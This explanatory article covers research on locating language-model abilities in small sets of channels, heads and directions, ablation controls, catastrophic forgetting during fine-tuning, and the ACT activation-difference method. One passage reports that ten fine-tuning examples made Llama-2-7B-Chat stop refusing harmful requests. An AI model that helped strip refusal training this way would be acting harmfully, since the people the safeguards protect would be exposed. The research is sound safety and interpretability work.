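# Locating language-model abilities in small sets of channels, and transferring or removing them

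## What would it mean for an ability to sit in a few channels?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one, from the text before it. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are billions of numbers, and this one process produces abilities as different as solving school mathematics, writing code and answering questions in Arabic. Research on ability localisation tries to find which parts of the network a given ability depends on. Some studies report that these parts are surprisingly small. In *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of related models and reported that the activity tied to an ability is concentrated in typically under 5% of channels. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026)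 switched off five of the 784 attention heads in Qwen-2.5-7B, and the model's score on a test of school mathematics fell by about 60 percentage points.

### Channels, neurons, heads and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back. A layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block (also called the MLP). *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes the attention block as moving information between token positions, and the feed-forward block as processing each token separately and holding about two thirds of the weights.

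The attention block has four weight matrices, or projections. The query and key projections produce numbers whose match determines how much one position draws on another. The value projection produces the content that moves, and the output projection turns the gathered content into an addition to the residual stream. Several units, called attention heads, do this in parallel. In most current models, the feed-forward block has three projections, called gate, up and down. The gate and up projections each expand the token's numbers into a longer list. The block passes the gate list through a nonlinear function and multiplies it entry by entry with the up list. The down projection then shrinks the product back to the width of the residual stream.

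All seven matrices do the same kind of arithmetic. Here is a 3-by-3 matrix applied to the input (1, 2, 1):

| Row of weights | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1) | 2×1 + 0×2 + 1×1 | 3 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0×1 + 1×2 + 0×1 | 2 |
| (1, −1, 2) | 1×1 − 1×2 + 2×1 | 1 |

Each row produces one output number. If the middle row becomes (0, 2, 0), only the middle number changes, and the output goes from (3, 2, 1) to (3, 4, 1). A channel is one of these outputs, and "the parameters of a channel" are the row that produces it. In the Qwen2.5-7B models that Jin and colleagues studied, the top 1% of channels is 17,505 channels, which implies a total of about 1.75 million per model. "A few channels" can therefore mean tens of thousands.

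A neuron is one hidden unit of the feed-forward block, meaning one entry of the vector that enters the down projection. In a gated block, each neuron combines two channels, one from the gate projection and one from the up projection, so neuron counts and channel counts are not comparable.

The output projection mixes the attention heads, so each channel coming out can contain something from every head, and no set of output channels corresponds to a single head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found working code that was written as if one did. It was supposed to switch off a single head of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads, but it zeroed a head-sized slice of channels after the projection. Huang compared it with a corrected version that zeroes the head's own slice before the projection. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured with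 the two versions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads didn't overlap.

A direction in activation space is a fixed mixture of many units, such as equal parts of neuron A and neuron B. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why the distinction between directions and individual units matters. In it, two neurons represent two features of the input, "is written in French" and "mentions a dog". If each neuron carries one feature, deleting neuron A removes French and leaves dogs alone. If the arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but no information is lost and the features still lie along separate directions. Deleting neuron A then leaves a single number from which French and dogs can't be told apart. An ability could therefore be perfectly separable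 as a direction without having a neuron or channel of its own.

Researchers call a unit polysemantic when it takes part in several unrelated functions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names. Rotation can produce such neurons, and so can superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored this hypothesis. Superposition works best when each feature is rare, because rare features seldom interfere with each other. Gurnee and colleagues studied seven models and found many polysemantic neurons in early layers. In middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to one feature, such as whether the text is Python code, though they thought it was not yet possible to establish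 this conclusively.

They also argue that neurons are a better place to look than the residual stream, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. This gives training some reason to line features up with neurons, but not with the stream's coordinates. If that's right, the type of channel matters too, since gate and up channels feed individual neurons, whereas output and down channels are only coordinates of the stream.

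### Necessary, sufficient, specific

A claim that mathematics sits in a set of 200 channels could mean three things, none of which implies another. The set may be necessary, meaning that the ability fails without it; sufficient, meaning that the set alone restores or supports the ability; or specific, meaning that other abilities do not depend on it.

A set of channels can be necessary for an ability without being specific to it or sufficient for it. In a hypothetical example, a model scores 80% on mathematics, 70% on French and 75% on code, and switching off 200 channels lowers the scores to 5%, 8% and 6%. The channels are necessary for mathematics but not specific to it, because the French and code scores also collapsed. Perhaps they do something as basic as tracking word order. A study that tested only mathematics would have reported them as mathematics channels. When the researchers instead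 keep these 200 channels and switch off all the others, the mathematics score falls to zero, so the channels are not sufficient either.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues found a single attention head whose removal lowered scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on code and 38 on general language tests. They filtered such "universal heads" out of their results. They describe the remaining heads, which were tied to single tasks, as "necessary, but not sufficient"; a model that kept only those heads performed badly.

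Sufficiency also has a weaker form, which matters more in practice. A researcher can copy the located channels from a model that has an ability into a related model that lacks it. If the ability then appears, the channels were enough when combined with the rest of the receiving model, but this doesn't show that they could produce the ability by themselves.

### Why activity is not enough

Most searches start by measuring activity. A researcher feeds a model Arabic text and finds the units that respond more to it than to other languages, or compares two models and finds where their activations differ most, as in the activation-difference method. Either way, the result is a correlation. A unit may be active on Arabic because the model needs it for Arabic, or because it responds to a by-product that later layers ignore. *CRANE* (2026), a study of language neurons, criticizes earlier work in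 its area for typically treating selective activity as functional importance.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, shows that features can respond strongly to an input but have little effect on the model's output. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a longer list of features of which few are active at once, and found features in GPT-2 small that responded very strongly to particular names. Switching off fifteen of them together left the model correct on 98% of prompts. The features had some causal effect, but the more selective ones tended to have less (r = −0.56).

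Researchers have long disagreed about whether highly selective units matter more to a network than unselective ones. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reviewed work that found they do not, as well as a study of linguistic features that found they do.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns of the opposite mistake: if several neurons carry the same information, removing any one of them changes little, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the information doesn't matter. When an ablation has little effect, the model can do without the ablated part, but that part may still contribute when it is present.

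### Switching a part off

Researchers usually use ablation, switching off a component to see what fails, to test whether the component causes an ability or only correlates with it. A transformer has no natural "off" value, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, so the researcher has to choose a number to replace the component's value. The common choices are zero and the component's average value over a set of texts.

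A channel might stay between 7 and 9 whatever the text. Setting it to zero gives the later layers a value that never occurred in training, and that alone may make them fail. Setting it to its average, say 8, removes only the variation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers the average because it deletes the information that changes between inputs and keeps what is constant. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) likewise found zero "too aggressive", because a cut-down model then had to retain more components to keep working.

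How much it matters whether activations are replaced with zero or with their average depends on the model and the claim. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared both methods on grammar tests. In five models whose average activations were close to zero, the two methods gave almost identical patterns of damage (correlations of 0.988 to 0.999). In GPT-2, where averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541. For the mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues measured a loss of 41 points with zero and 36 with the average, a difference too small to change the conclusion.

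Sufficiency tests are much more sensitive to the choice of replacement value than necessity tests, because they replace nearly everything. In *Through the Looking Glass*, the necessity score for one set of components stayed between 74% and 81% regardless of the replacement value. When only those components were kept, the model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases if the rest were set to zero, 5% if they were set to averages, and 3% if they were set to values from a different input.

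Removing almost any part of a network does some harm, so the damage from removing located units has to be compared with the damage from removing random ones. In the grammar study, setting the located 1% of units to an average value reduced performance by 7.88%, but doing the same to random units reduced it by 5.82%, so only about two points of the loss are specific to the located units. The difference is much larger for the mathematics heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing them lowered the test score by 41 points, while removing five random heads lowered it by about 6.

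A random set can still be an unfair comparison if it is smaller than the located set or sits in layers that matter less. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, use a random control with the same number of components and the same mix of heads and feed-forward blocks, and count only the damage beyond what the control causes. Huang also matches the layers. A stricter control matches the size of the disturbance too. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) shifted an equal number of random neurons in the same layers as far from their usual values as the language neurons had moved, and got about 1% of the effect. This is good evidence that the damage came from which neurons moved rather than how far they moved.

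None of these controls tests specificity. Testing it requires measuring other abilities that the model actually has. GPT-2 small scored 0% on Huang's arithmetic questions, so accuracy could not show whether an ablation harmed its arithmetic. Huang therefore measured the probability the model gave to the right answer, which can fall even when accuracy is already zero. Five heads chosen for a word-copying task easily beat the random and layer-matched controls, but the evidence that they were specific to copying was weak (p = 0.078) and got weaker in a larger rerun (p = 0.274).

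### Task vectors

Ablation removes part of a model, but to move an ability from one model to another, researchers mostly work with differences between weights. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) defines a task vector as a model's weights after training on a task minus its weights before. If a model had only two weights, (3, 5) before training and (4, 3) after, the task vector would be (1, −2). Adding it to a related model with weights (2, 6) gives (3, 4). Researchers usually multiply the vector by a scaling factor first, and a factor of one half gives (2.5, 5). Subtracting the full vector from the original model moves its weights in the opposite direction from training, to (2, 7).

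Subtraction can make a model worse at one task with little effect on others. In a large image model, it lowered average accuracy on eight target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, and accuracy on an unrelated control task from 75.5% to 72.9%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size in each layer lowered accuracy on the control task by the same amount, but lowered average accuracy on the target tasks only to 60.9%.

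Applying a whole task vector changes every weight that training changed. If an ability sits in a few channels, transferring only part of the vector may be enough. Jin and colleagues use a list of selected channels, called a mask, and apply the vector only to those channels' rows. If the mask in the small example contains only the first weight, the related model's weights go from (2, 6) to (3, 6).

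### Two expectations

It is reasonable to expect sparse, specialised parts, because mathematics and French grammar call for different computations and keeping them apart would limit interference. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 46 tasks in six models by removing the 0.1% of neurons that seemed most important for each task. Removing neurons chosen for one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%.

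There are also decent reasons to expect tasks to share channels. Every task requires the model to recognise words and track their positions, and superposition lets unrelated features occupy the same units. Li and Subramani found both sharing and specialisation, depending on the size of the unit. They compared the damage from removing the parts located for a task with the damage from removing parts located for other tasks. For whole heads and feed-forward blocks, the difference was as small as 0.7 percentage points, so these parts were hardly specific to their task. For individual neurons, it was 27 to 29 points. But the neurons varied from one example to the next, and those that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the neurons located for a typical example. An ability such as mathematics may therefore depend on a selection of neurons that changes with the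 example.

Directions, which span many units, complicate the picture further. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) forced the single neurons most selective for a concept to stay active, which made the text worse without turning it to the concept. When they added a direction for Paris, a neutral story shifted towards the Eiffel Tower and stayed fluent.

Whether an ability sits in a few channels matters for repairing models, combining them and deleting abilities from them. Training a model further on one domain can cause catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of earlier abilities, and copying back a small set of channels would repair this with little compute. This needs only the weaker kind of sufficiency, but the copied rows must be specific enough not to overwrite what the specialised model is good at. Combining several specialised models into one,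 known as model merging, requires that the selected parts overlap little or still work when added together where they do. Deleting an unwanted ability, such as knowledge useful for making weapons, is the most demanding, because the parts must be necessary for that ability and for little else, and the model must have no other route that could take over once they are gone.

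## What do language models lose when they are specialised?

Developers specialise a language model by training it further on one domain, language or skill. They usually use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. For each batch of examples, the training program computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the example answers a low probability. It then calculates the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts every weight by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If all the examples are Python code, the loss measures only how well the model predicts Python. Training also changes weights that the model uses for French, but the loss does not rise when its French gets worse.

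A model with two weights can show the effect. Its output is the first weight times the first input, plus the second weight times the second input. With weights (1, 1), the model correctly outputs 2 for an old example with input (1, 1). In a new example, the input (1, 0) should give 3, but the model outputs 1. The second weight has no influence on this example, so training changes only the first weight, which rises to 3. The model now gets the new example right, but it outputs 4 for the old one. Weights of (3, −1) would have got both right, but training didn't find them because the old example was no longer in the loss.

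Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, saw the same forgetting in a small transformer that learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition one after another, with accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsing. They then had the model generate examples of its old tasks before each new one and mixed them into the training data. This technique, called replay, eliminated the forgetting. Replay works only if the model has room for both tasks. In the two-weight model, the second weight was free to compensate. A language model with 6 million parameters and an extremely long pretraining run had no spare capacity, and could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same size with a much shorter pretraining run could learn Spanish and keep its English.

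Researchers described catastrophic forgetting in small networks as early as 1989. In 2017, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights, more heavily for those that matter more to the old task. In an early study of language models, first posted in 2023, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to 7 billion parameters. They reported a drop of about 10% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with worse forgetting in larger models.

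### Counting individual answers

Luo and colleagues compared average scores before and after training. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, object that averages hide losses, because learning the name of one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They track each question separately. Here is a hypothetical model that answers 100 four-option questions before and after specialisation:

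| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| Wrong before | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Average accuracy is 70% both times, but the model has lost 12 of its 70 correct answers and gained 12 others. Harmon and colleagues call the right-to-wrong changes forgetting and the wrong-to-right changes backward transfer.

Some of the 12 may originally have been lucky guesses. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random. With four options, random picks are wrong three times out of four, so 30 wrong answers imply 10 lucky ones, and the model really knew 60 answers. In general, the share of questions answered correctly by luck is (1 − a)/(k − 1), where a is the accuracy and k the number of options. They multiply this share before training by the error rate after training, 0.10 × 0.30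 = 0.03, and subtract the result from the 12%. Corrected forgetting in the example is therefore 9%, out of a possible 60%.

This correction may well be too small. It applies the overall error rate of 30% to the ten lucky guesses, but if the model still doesn't know those answers, it should get 75% of them wrong the second time. Luck would then explain 7.5 of the 12 losses instead of 3. But a model that tends to repeat its guesses would lose fewer answers by chance. Differences of a few points between models are therefore weak evidence about what they know.

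### Which kinds of training lose most

Harmon and colleagues compared about 30 publicly released models with the models they came from, on 12 benchmarks covering nearly 100 subjects. The table gives the range of corrected results for each kind of training, as percentages of questions, averaged over subject groups.

| Further training | Models | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on code or mathematics | 5 | 6.4–12.9 | 4.2–6.3 |
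| Instruction tuning | 9 | 6.7–13.0 | 7.4–11.4 |
| Reasoning, starting from a base model | 5 | 5.4–21.4 | 6.7–15.4 |
| Reasoning, starting from an instruction-tuned model, little data | 5 | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
| Reasoning, starting from an instruction-tuned model, much data | 7 | 1.3–28.8 | 1.4–9.7 |

Instruction tuning teaches a model to respond to requests, and reasoning training teaches it to work through a problem before answering. Both can bring large gains in mathematics. Among the four general Qwen2.5 models, instruction tuning turned 16% to 19% of the mathematics questions from wrong to right. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 7.6% of answers went from right to wrong and 6.2% from wrong to right, so comparing average scores would miss most of the forgetting.

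The kind of training seems to matter less than how narrow the data are. OpenMath2, a mathematics model with 8 billion parameters, lost 28.8%, more than half of what it could have lost. Two models specialised in reasoning about code lost 14.9% and 17.7%. OpenThinker2-32B, trained on a broader mix, lost only 2.9%. But these models also differ in size and starting point, and Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the results in the last row of the table. Larger models tended to forget slightly less, contrary to Luo and colleagues' finding.

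Qwen's mathematics models are a clear example of specialisation making models worse at other subjects. The 7-billion-parameter version lost 12.9% of its answers after further pretraining on mathematics, with the worst losses in the liberal arts (20.0%) and substantial ones in science. It lost another 21.4% in the next stage of training, which produced Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the model Jin and colleagues used in their search for ability channels. Harmon and colleagues attribute the second loss mainly to the model following the prompt poorly and sometimes producing random text in several languages.

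Overall, they found far less forgetting than earlier research had suggested. But their benchmarks are all multiple-choice, and other tests show greater losses. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning lowered scores for general capabilities, such as following instructions and understanding several languages, by an average of 33.2 percentage points.

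### Averaging with the original model

If specialisation moves the weights too far, one remedy is to move them part of the way back. Harmon and colleagues tried this by merging three specialised models with their predecessors. In the simplest version, each merged weight is α times the old weight plus (1 − α) times the new one. With α = 0.2, a weight that training moved from 3 to 4 ends up at 3.8.

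Merging did not reliably reduce forgetting. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and OpenThinker3-7B, mixing in even a small share of the old weights made the model worse, and some of the merged OpenThinker3 models repeated words and phrases, often without giving an answer. OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall but still lost some answers. These tests merged only two models at a time, while earlier successes often combined eight or more. Harmon and colleagues suspect that their models had also drifted further apart than those in earlier work. The results are still a reason to choose more selectively which weights to change.

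### How far the model moves

Reinforcement learning often does less damage than supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training raises the probability of those that scored well. This is called on-policy training because the data come from the current model. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained four Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. Reinforcement learning improved the target task with hardly any loss elsewhere, while supervised fine-tuning improved it but made the models worse at other tasks. Adding an explicit penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference in most settings. The researchers concluded that on-policy data explained the reduced forgetting. They also found that fine-tuning on answers the model generated at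 the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer a more general explanation. They measured how far the trained model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's, using the KL divergence:

KL = Σ π₀(y) · log(π₀(y)/π(y))

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives to answer y, π(y) is the probability after training, and the sum runs over all answers. Suppose a question has two correct answers, which the original model gives 90% and 10% of the time. The divergence is 0 if training leaves these probabilities unchanged and about 1.76 if it reverses them, even though the model is still always right. Supervised training can cause such a reversal because whoever wrote the examples preferred the second answer. Reinforcement learning rewards both answers, so it doesn't push the model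 to switch between them.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea in a small image network trained to answer with any even digit when shown an even one, and any odd digit when shown an odd one. They measured forgetting by how much worse the network became at recognising clothing. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this network, and 71% in their language-model experiments. In the image network, measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%, and changes in activations explained 52% to 55%. A large change in a model's activations is therefore only a moderate sign that it has lost something, which is a reason for caution about any method that looks for abilities by comparing activations.

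When Shenfeld and colleagues chose training labels to minimise divergence from the original model, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On-policy training therefore seems to be one way of staying close to the original model, and other ways might also work. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simplified classifier and reaches the related conclusion that training on entirely correct examples can still disrupt earlier predictions if it also fits the examples' style.

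Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that on-policy data is what prevents forgetting, and argue that much of the gap comes from the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. When they repeated an experiment that taught Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools, with a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model scored 1.03 points lower on tool use but kept 9.27 points more of its earlier abilities. They also revisited the case where Chen and colleagues saw the most forgetting from supervised fine-tuning, and found settings that matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but in their test the model never reached the same performance on the target task.

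On-policy training kept an advantage in one of Joshi and colleagues' three main tests. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained for the US bar exam and allowed to lose at most 3 points of earlier ability, ordinary fine-tuning raised its exam score by 7.3 points, while self-distillation, an on-policy variant, raised it by 18.5. Shenfeld and colleagues had also varied their training settings across dozens of models and still found a gap, so the dispute isn't settled. Most plausibly, on-policy training helps but isn't essential. A low learning rate may work for the same reason, since smaller steps could also keep the model's answers close to the original's.

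*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) tracked the attention heads of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct while it learned to answer science questions. The model learned faster with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning did more damage to the groups of heads that the model relied on for earlier tasks. The comparison covers only one model and one new task.

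Developers who can still influence the training can also use replay or train only selected parameters, but neither remedy helps someone who has only the finished model. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) replayed earlier tasks by training models on their own answers to them. In the hardest test, this cut the average drop on those tasks from 13.93 points to 0.65, with 10% of the usual amount of replay data.

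### Lost knowledge or lost access

A model can fail a question because it has lost the knowledge, or because it still has the knowledge but no longer produces it when asked. When Harmon and colleagues read individual answers, they found many failures of the second kind. A coding model asked about a US president might answer and then carry on writing code, so the scoring program had trouble finding the answer. Other models gave a number where the test required a letter. The coding models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when given only the question, but much less when the prompt included a few worked examples.

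Joshi and colleagues found a similar pattern. Most of the losses came from tests in which the model has to write something, such as code, a mathematical solution or a refusal, while scores on multiple-choice tests stayed comparatively stable. The models may have kept their knowledge and become worse only at expressing it, but the two groups of tests also cover different subjects, which could also explain the difference. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same ability in both formats. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) does something close to this by checking whether a fine-tuned model still recognises facts that it fails to state.

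The most direct test of whether a model has lost an ability is to retrain it briefly and see whether the ability comes back. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, taught a model invented biographies of 100,000 people and then trained it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

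Zheng and colleagues checked whether the facts were gone by retraining the model on half of the old questions and testing it on the other half. The facts in one half could not be inferred from those in the other, so a model that had lost them would have scored close to zero. When tested this way, the model scored nearly 100% just after the collapse and 96% at the end of training on the new people. Almost all of the knowledge was therefore intact, and Zheng and colleagues call this kind of collapse spurious forgetting.

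The test works because an invented birthday can't be guessed from other birthdays. Mathematics is different, because practising on half of the problems can teach a model to solve the rest. A fair test of mathematics would give the same practice to a second model that never had the ability. If the specialised model improved much faster than the second, it had probably kept some of the ability. In another result from Zheng and colleagues, ten training examples made Llama-2-7B-Chat stop refusing harmful requests, and ten examples of refusals then brought its safety score back from 0% to about 99%. The earlier safety training probably survived, but the recovery alone doesn't rule out that the model learned to refuse afresh.

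Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how training can hide facts without erasing them. Their model also learned invented biographies, but the answers came from two separate lists, A and B. The researchers then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from list B. Questions about hometowns resemble each other, so the early training steps raised the scores of list B answers for everyone, including people the model had already been trained on. In a simplified example, Boston and Lyon are on list A, and Osaka is on list B. For a person from Boston, the model might at first score Boston at 6, Osaka at 3 and Lyon at 2. If every city on list B gains 4 points, Osaka beats Boston by 7 to 6. The model still ranks Boston above Lyon, so it hasn't lost the fact about this person. Subtracting the 4 points from every list B city makes Boston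 the top answer again.

The experiment matched this account. Recall of the list A facts collapsed, then partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, although none of the old ones reappeared in training. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift from the scores, the collapse vanished. A slow decline remained. This was real forgetting, because training also altered each fact's own representation a little, and those changes added up.

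They found the same combination in OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text. After training it on new facts, they took the change in each weight matrix and removed its strongest direction. This brought back most of the old facts, though recall of the new ones got somewhat worse. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. They tested only one pretrained model, and only factual recall, so it is not yet clear how much of the loss in mathematics or languages happens this way.

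The direction they removed ran through every weight matrix in the model's layers. A diffuse change can therefore remove an ability even if the ability sits in a few channels. If channels copied from another model bring back an ability that the receiving model once had, they may therefore only have restored its access to knowledge that was still there. To show that the channels carry the knowledge themselves, researchers would have to copy them into a model that never had it.

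## How do activation differences pick out channels?

Jin and colleagues' method, Activation-Guided Channel-wise Ability Transfer (ACT), locates channels in one model and then copies them into another. It chooses the channels by comparing two models that started from the same pretrained model and then received different training.

The main comparison is between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general assistant, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which is better at mathematics in English and Chinese but worse at other subjects and languages. To find the channels for science in Arabic, Jin and colleagues give both models the same 1,500 Arabic science questions together with their answers. Because the models read these answers instead of writing their own, the text is identical token for token. At each answer token, the researchers record every channel's value in both models and take the absolute difference.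 They then average over all answer tokens:

Δaᵢ = (1/T) · Σₜ |aᵢ,ₜ(A) − aᵢ,ₜ(B)|

Here aᵢ,ₜ(A) and aᵢ,ₜ(B) are the values of channel i at answer token t in models A and B, and T is the number of answer tokens. Jin and colleagues rank the channels of all layers together and keep the top 1% as the mask for Arabic science. They repeat this for mathematics and science in 11 languages, so each ability in their study pairs a language with a domain.

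The formula averages absolute differences, so the ranking doesn't distinguish a steady shift from a fluctuation. A channel that is 3 higher in model A at one token and 3 lower at the next has an average difference of 3, the same as a channel that is 3 higher at both. Swapping the models also leaves the ranking unchanged. A channel can rank high because its activations differ between the two models on Arabic science text, even if neither model needs it to answer correctly.

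Size matters too. Here is a hypothetical model with five channels, reduced to a single token:

| Channel | General model | Mathematics model | Absolute difference | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 412 | 12 | 3% |
| B | 2 | 6 | 4 | 200% |
| C | 10 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| D | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 300% |
| E | 5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 10% |

ACT ranks channel A first, although it changed by only 3%. Channel D quadrupled but comes fourth. Dividing each difference by the channel's usual size would put D first and A last, but a channel that stays near zero can show a huge relative change with no effect on later layers. Neither ranking measures how strongly the change affects the rest of the network, which is what matters for an ability.

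The scale of some channels is also arbitrary. Multiplying one row of the up projection by ten and dividing the matching column of the down projection by ten does not change the feed-forward block's output. Doing this to both models leaves their behavior the same but makes the activation difference on that channel ten times as large, which may move the channel into the top 1%.

### Counting the channels

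PyTorch's *model builders*, ready-made definitions of well-known models, give the dimensions needed to count the channels of Qwen2.5-7B. The model has 28 layers and a residual stream 3,584 numbers wide. In each layer, the query, output and down projections produce 3,584 channels each, and the gate and up projections 18,944 each. The key and value projections produce 512 each, because several query heads share one key head and one value head. Jin and colleagues also include the outputs of the normalisation steps, which rescale the residual stream before each block. Each layer has two of these steps, which bring its total to 56,832 channels.

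The model has an embedding, a final normalisation step and 152,064 vocabulary outputs outside its layers. The embedding turns each input token into 3,584 numbers, and each vocabulary output is a score for one possible next token.

| Part of Qwen2.5-7B | Channels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gate and up projections | 1,060,864 | 60.6% |
| Query, output and down projections | 301,056 | 17.2% |
| Normalisation steps | 204,288 | 11.7% |
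| Vocabulary outputs | 152,064 | 8.7% |
| Key and value projections | 28,672 | 1.6% |
| Embedding | 3,584 | 0.2% |
| Total | 1,750,528 | 100% |

One percent of this total is 17,505, exactly the size of the masks that Jin and colleagues report. Most of the candidates are gate and up channels, but 152,064 are vocabulary outputs, nearly nine times the number of places in a mask. The method doesn't suit these outputs well, because the model converts their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the gaps between scores. If the mathematics model scored every token 5 points higher than the general model, the two would make identical predictions, but every vocabulary output would show an activation difference of 5.

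### A heavy tail

In the Qwen2.5 pair, the distribution of average differences is heavy-tailed: typical values are around 1 and about 99% of channels fall below 4.5, but the largest reach about 1,000. Jin and colleagues found the same shape in a smaller pair with 1.5 billion parameters, in Qwen2.5 models specialised for code, and in three models built on LLaMA-2-13B, where typical differences were about 0.1 and the largest around 10. Large differences occurred throughout the network, and no single layer or type of matrix dominated, though the extremes were somewhat larger in deeper layers and the vocabulary outputs.

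These distributions are the main basis for the claim that an ability's activity is concentrated in under 5% of channels. The size of the masks is not evidence for it, because selecting the top 1% of channels gives a mask of that size whether or not the ability is localised. Even when the distribution has a heavy tail, most of the change can lie outside the mask. For example, if the top 1% of channels differ by 20 on average and the other 99% by 1, the top channels contribute 0.20 of the overall average of 1.19, or about 17% of the total difference.

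A heavy tail in the differences could also arise without any localised ability, because channels differ greatly in scale. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few values in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA-2-7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. If further training changed every value by 5%, the largest would change by 131 and the median by 0.01.

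### Channels that are always large

These values, which Sun and colleagues call massive activations, hardly depend on the text. The largest one in LLaMA-2-7B averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141. Setting four massive activations to zero lowered the model's average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their averages left it at 68.94%. They seem to work as constants that the model needs for any text. A mask for mathematics that included them would therefore contain something necessary for mathematics but not specific to it.

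*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports the same constancy in a newer model, Qwen3-4B, where the affected token's activations have a very similar size and direction across tasks and inputs.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations to their source in six models from four families. In each model, a single input channel of one early feed-forward block controls whether they appear. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, it is channel 894. In one example, the first token had a value of 8.8 on this channel and values below 2 on all the others. Mao and colleagues then fed the block random numbers and moved the largest one to channel 894, and massive activations appeared. When they moved it to channel 0 or channel 1742 instead, none appeared.

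Under their explanation, a small change in channel 894 can produce a large one in the block's output. When the channel's value is large, the gate and up lists both grow roughly in proportion to it, and the block multiplies them, so the output grows roughly with the square of that value. If training raised the channel by 10%, from 8.8 to about 9.7, an output of 400 would rise by about 21%, to 484. The activation difference would be about 0.9 at channel 894 and 84 at the output channel, so ACT would rank the output channel far above channel 894, which caused the change.

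Massive activations probably don't dominate ACT's masks, because they occur on very few tokens. In LLaMA-2-13B, Sun and colleagues found them only on the first token of a text. That token is part of the question, and ACT averages over the answer. In some other models, they also occur on punctuation and on words such as "and" or "of", which can appear in the answer. Averaging still makes their effect small, since a difference of 100 on one answer token in 200 adds only 0.5 to the average.

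Outlier features, which are dimensions with large values on many tokens, are more likely to cause trouble because averaging dilutes them much less. Sun and colleagues found 10 of them in LLaMA-2-7B and 25 in LLaMA-2-13B, and none were dimensions with massive activations.

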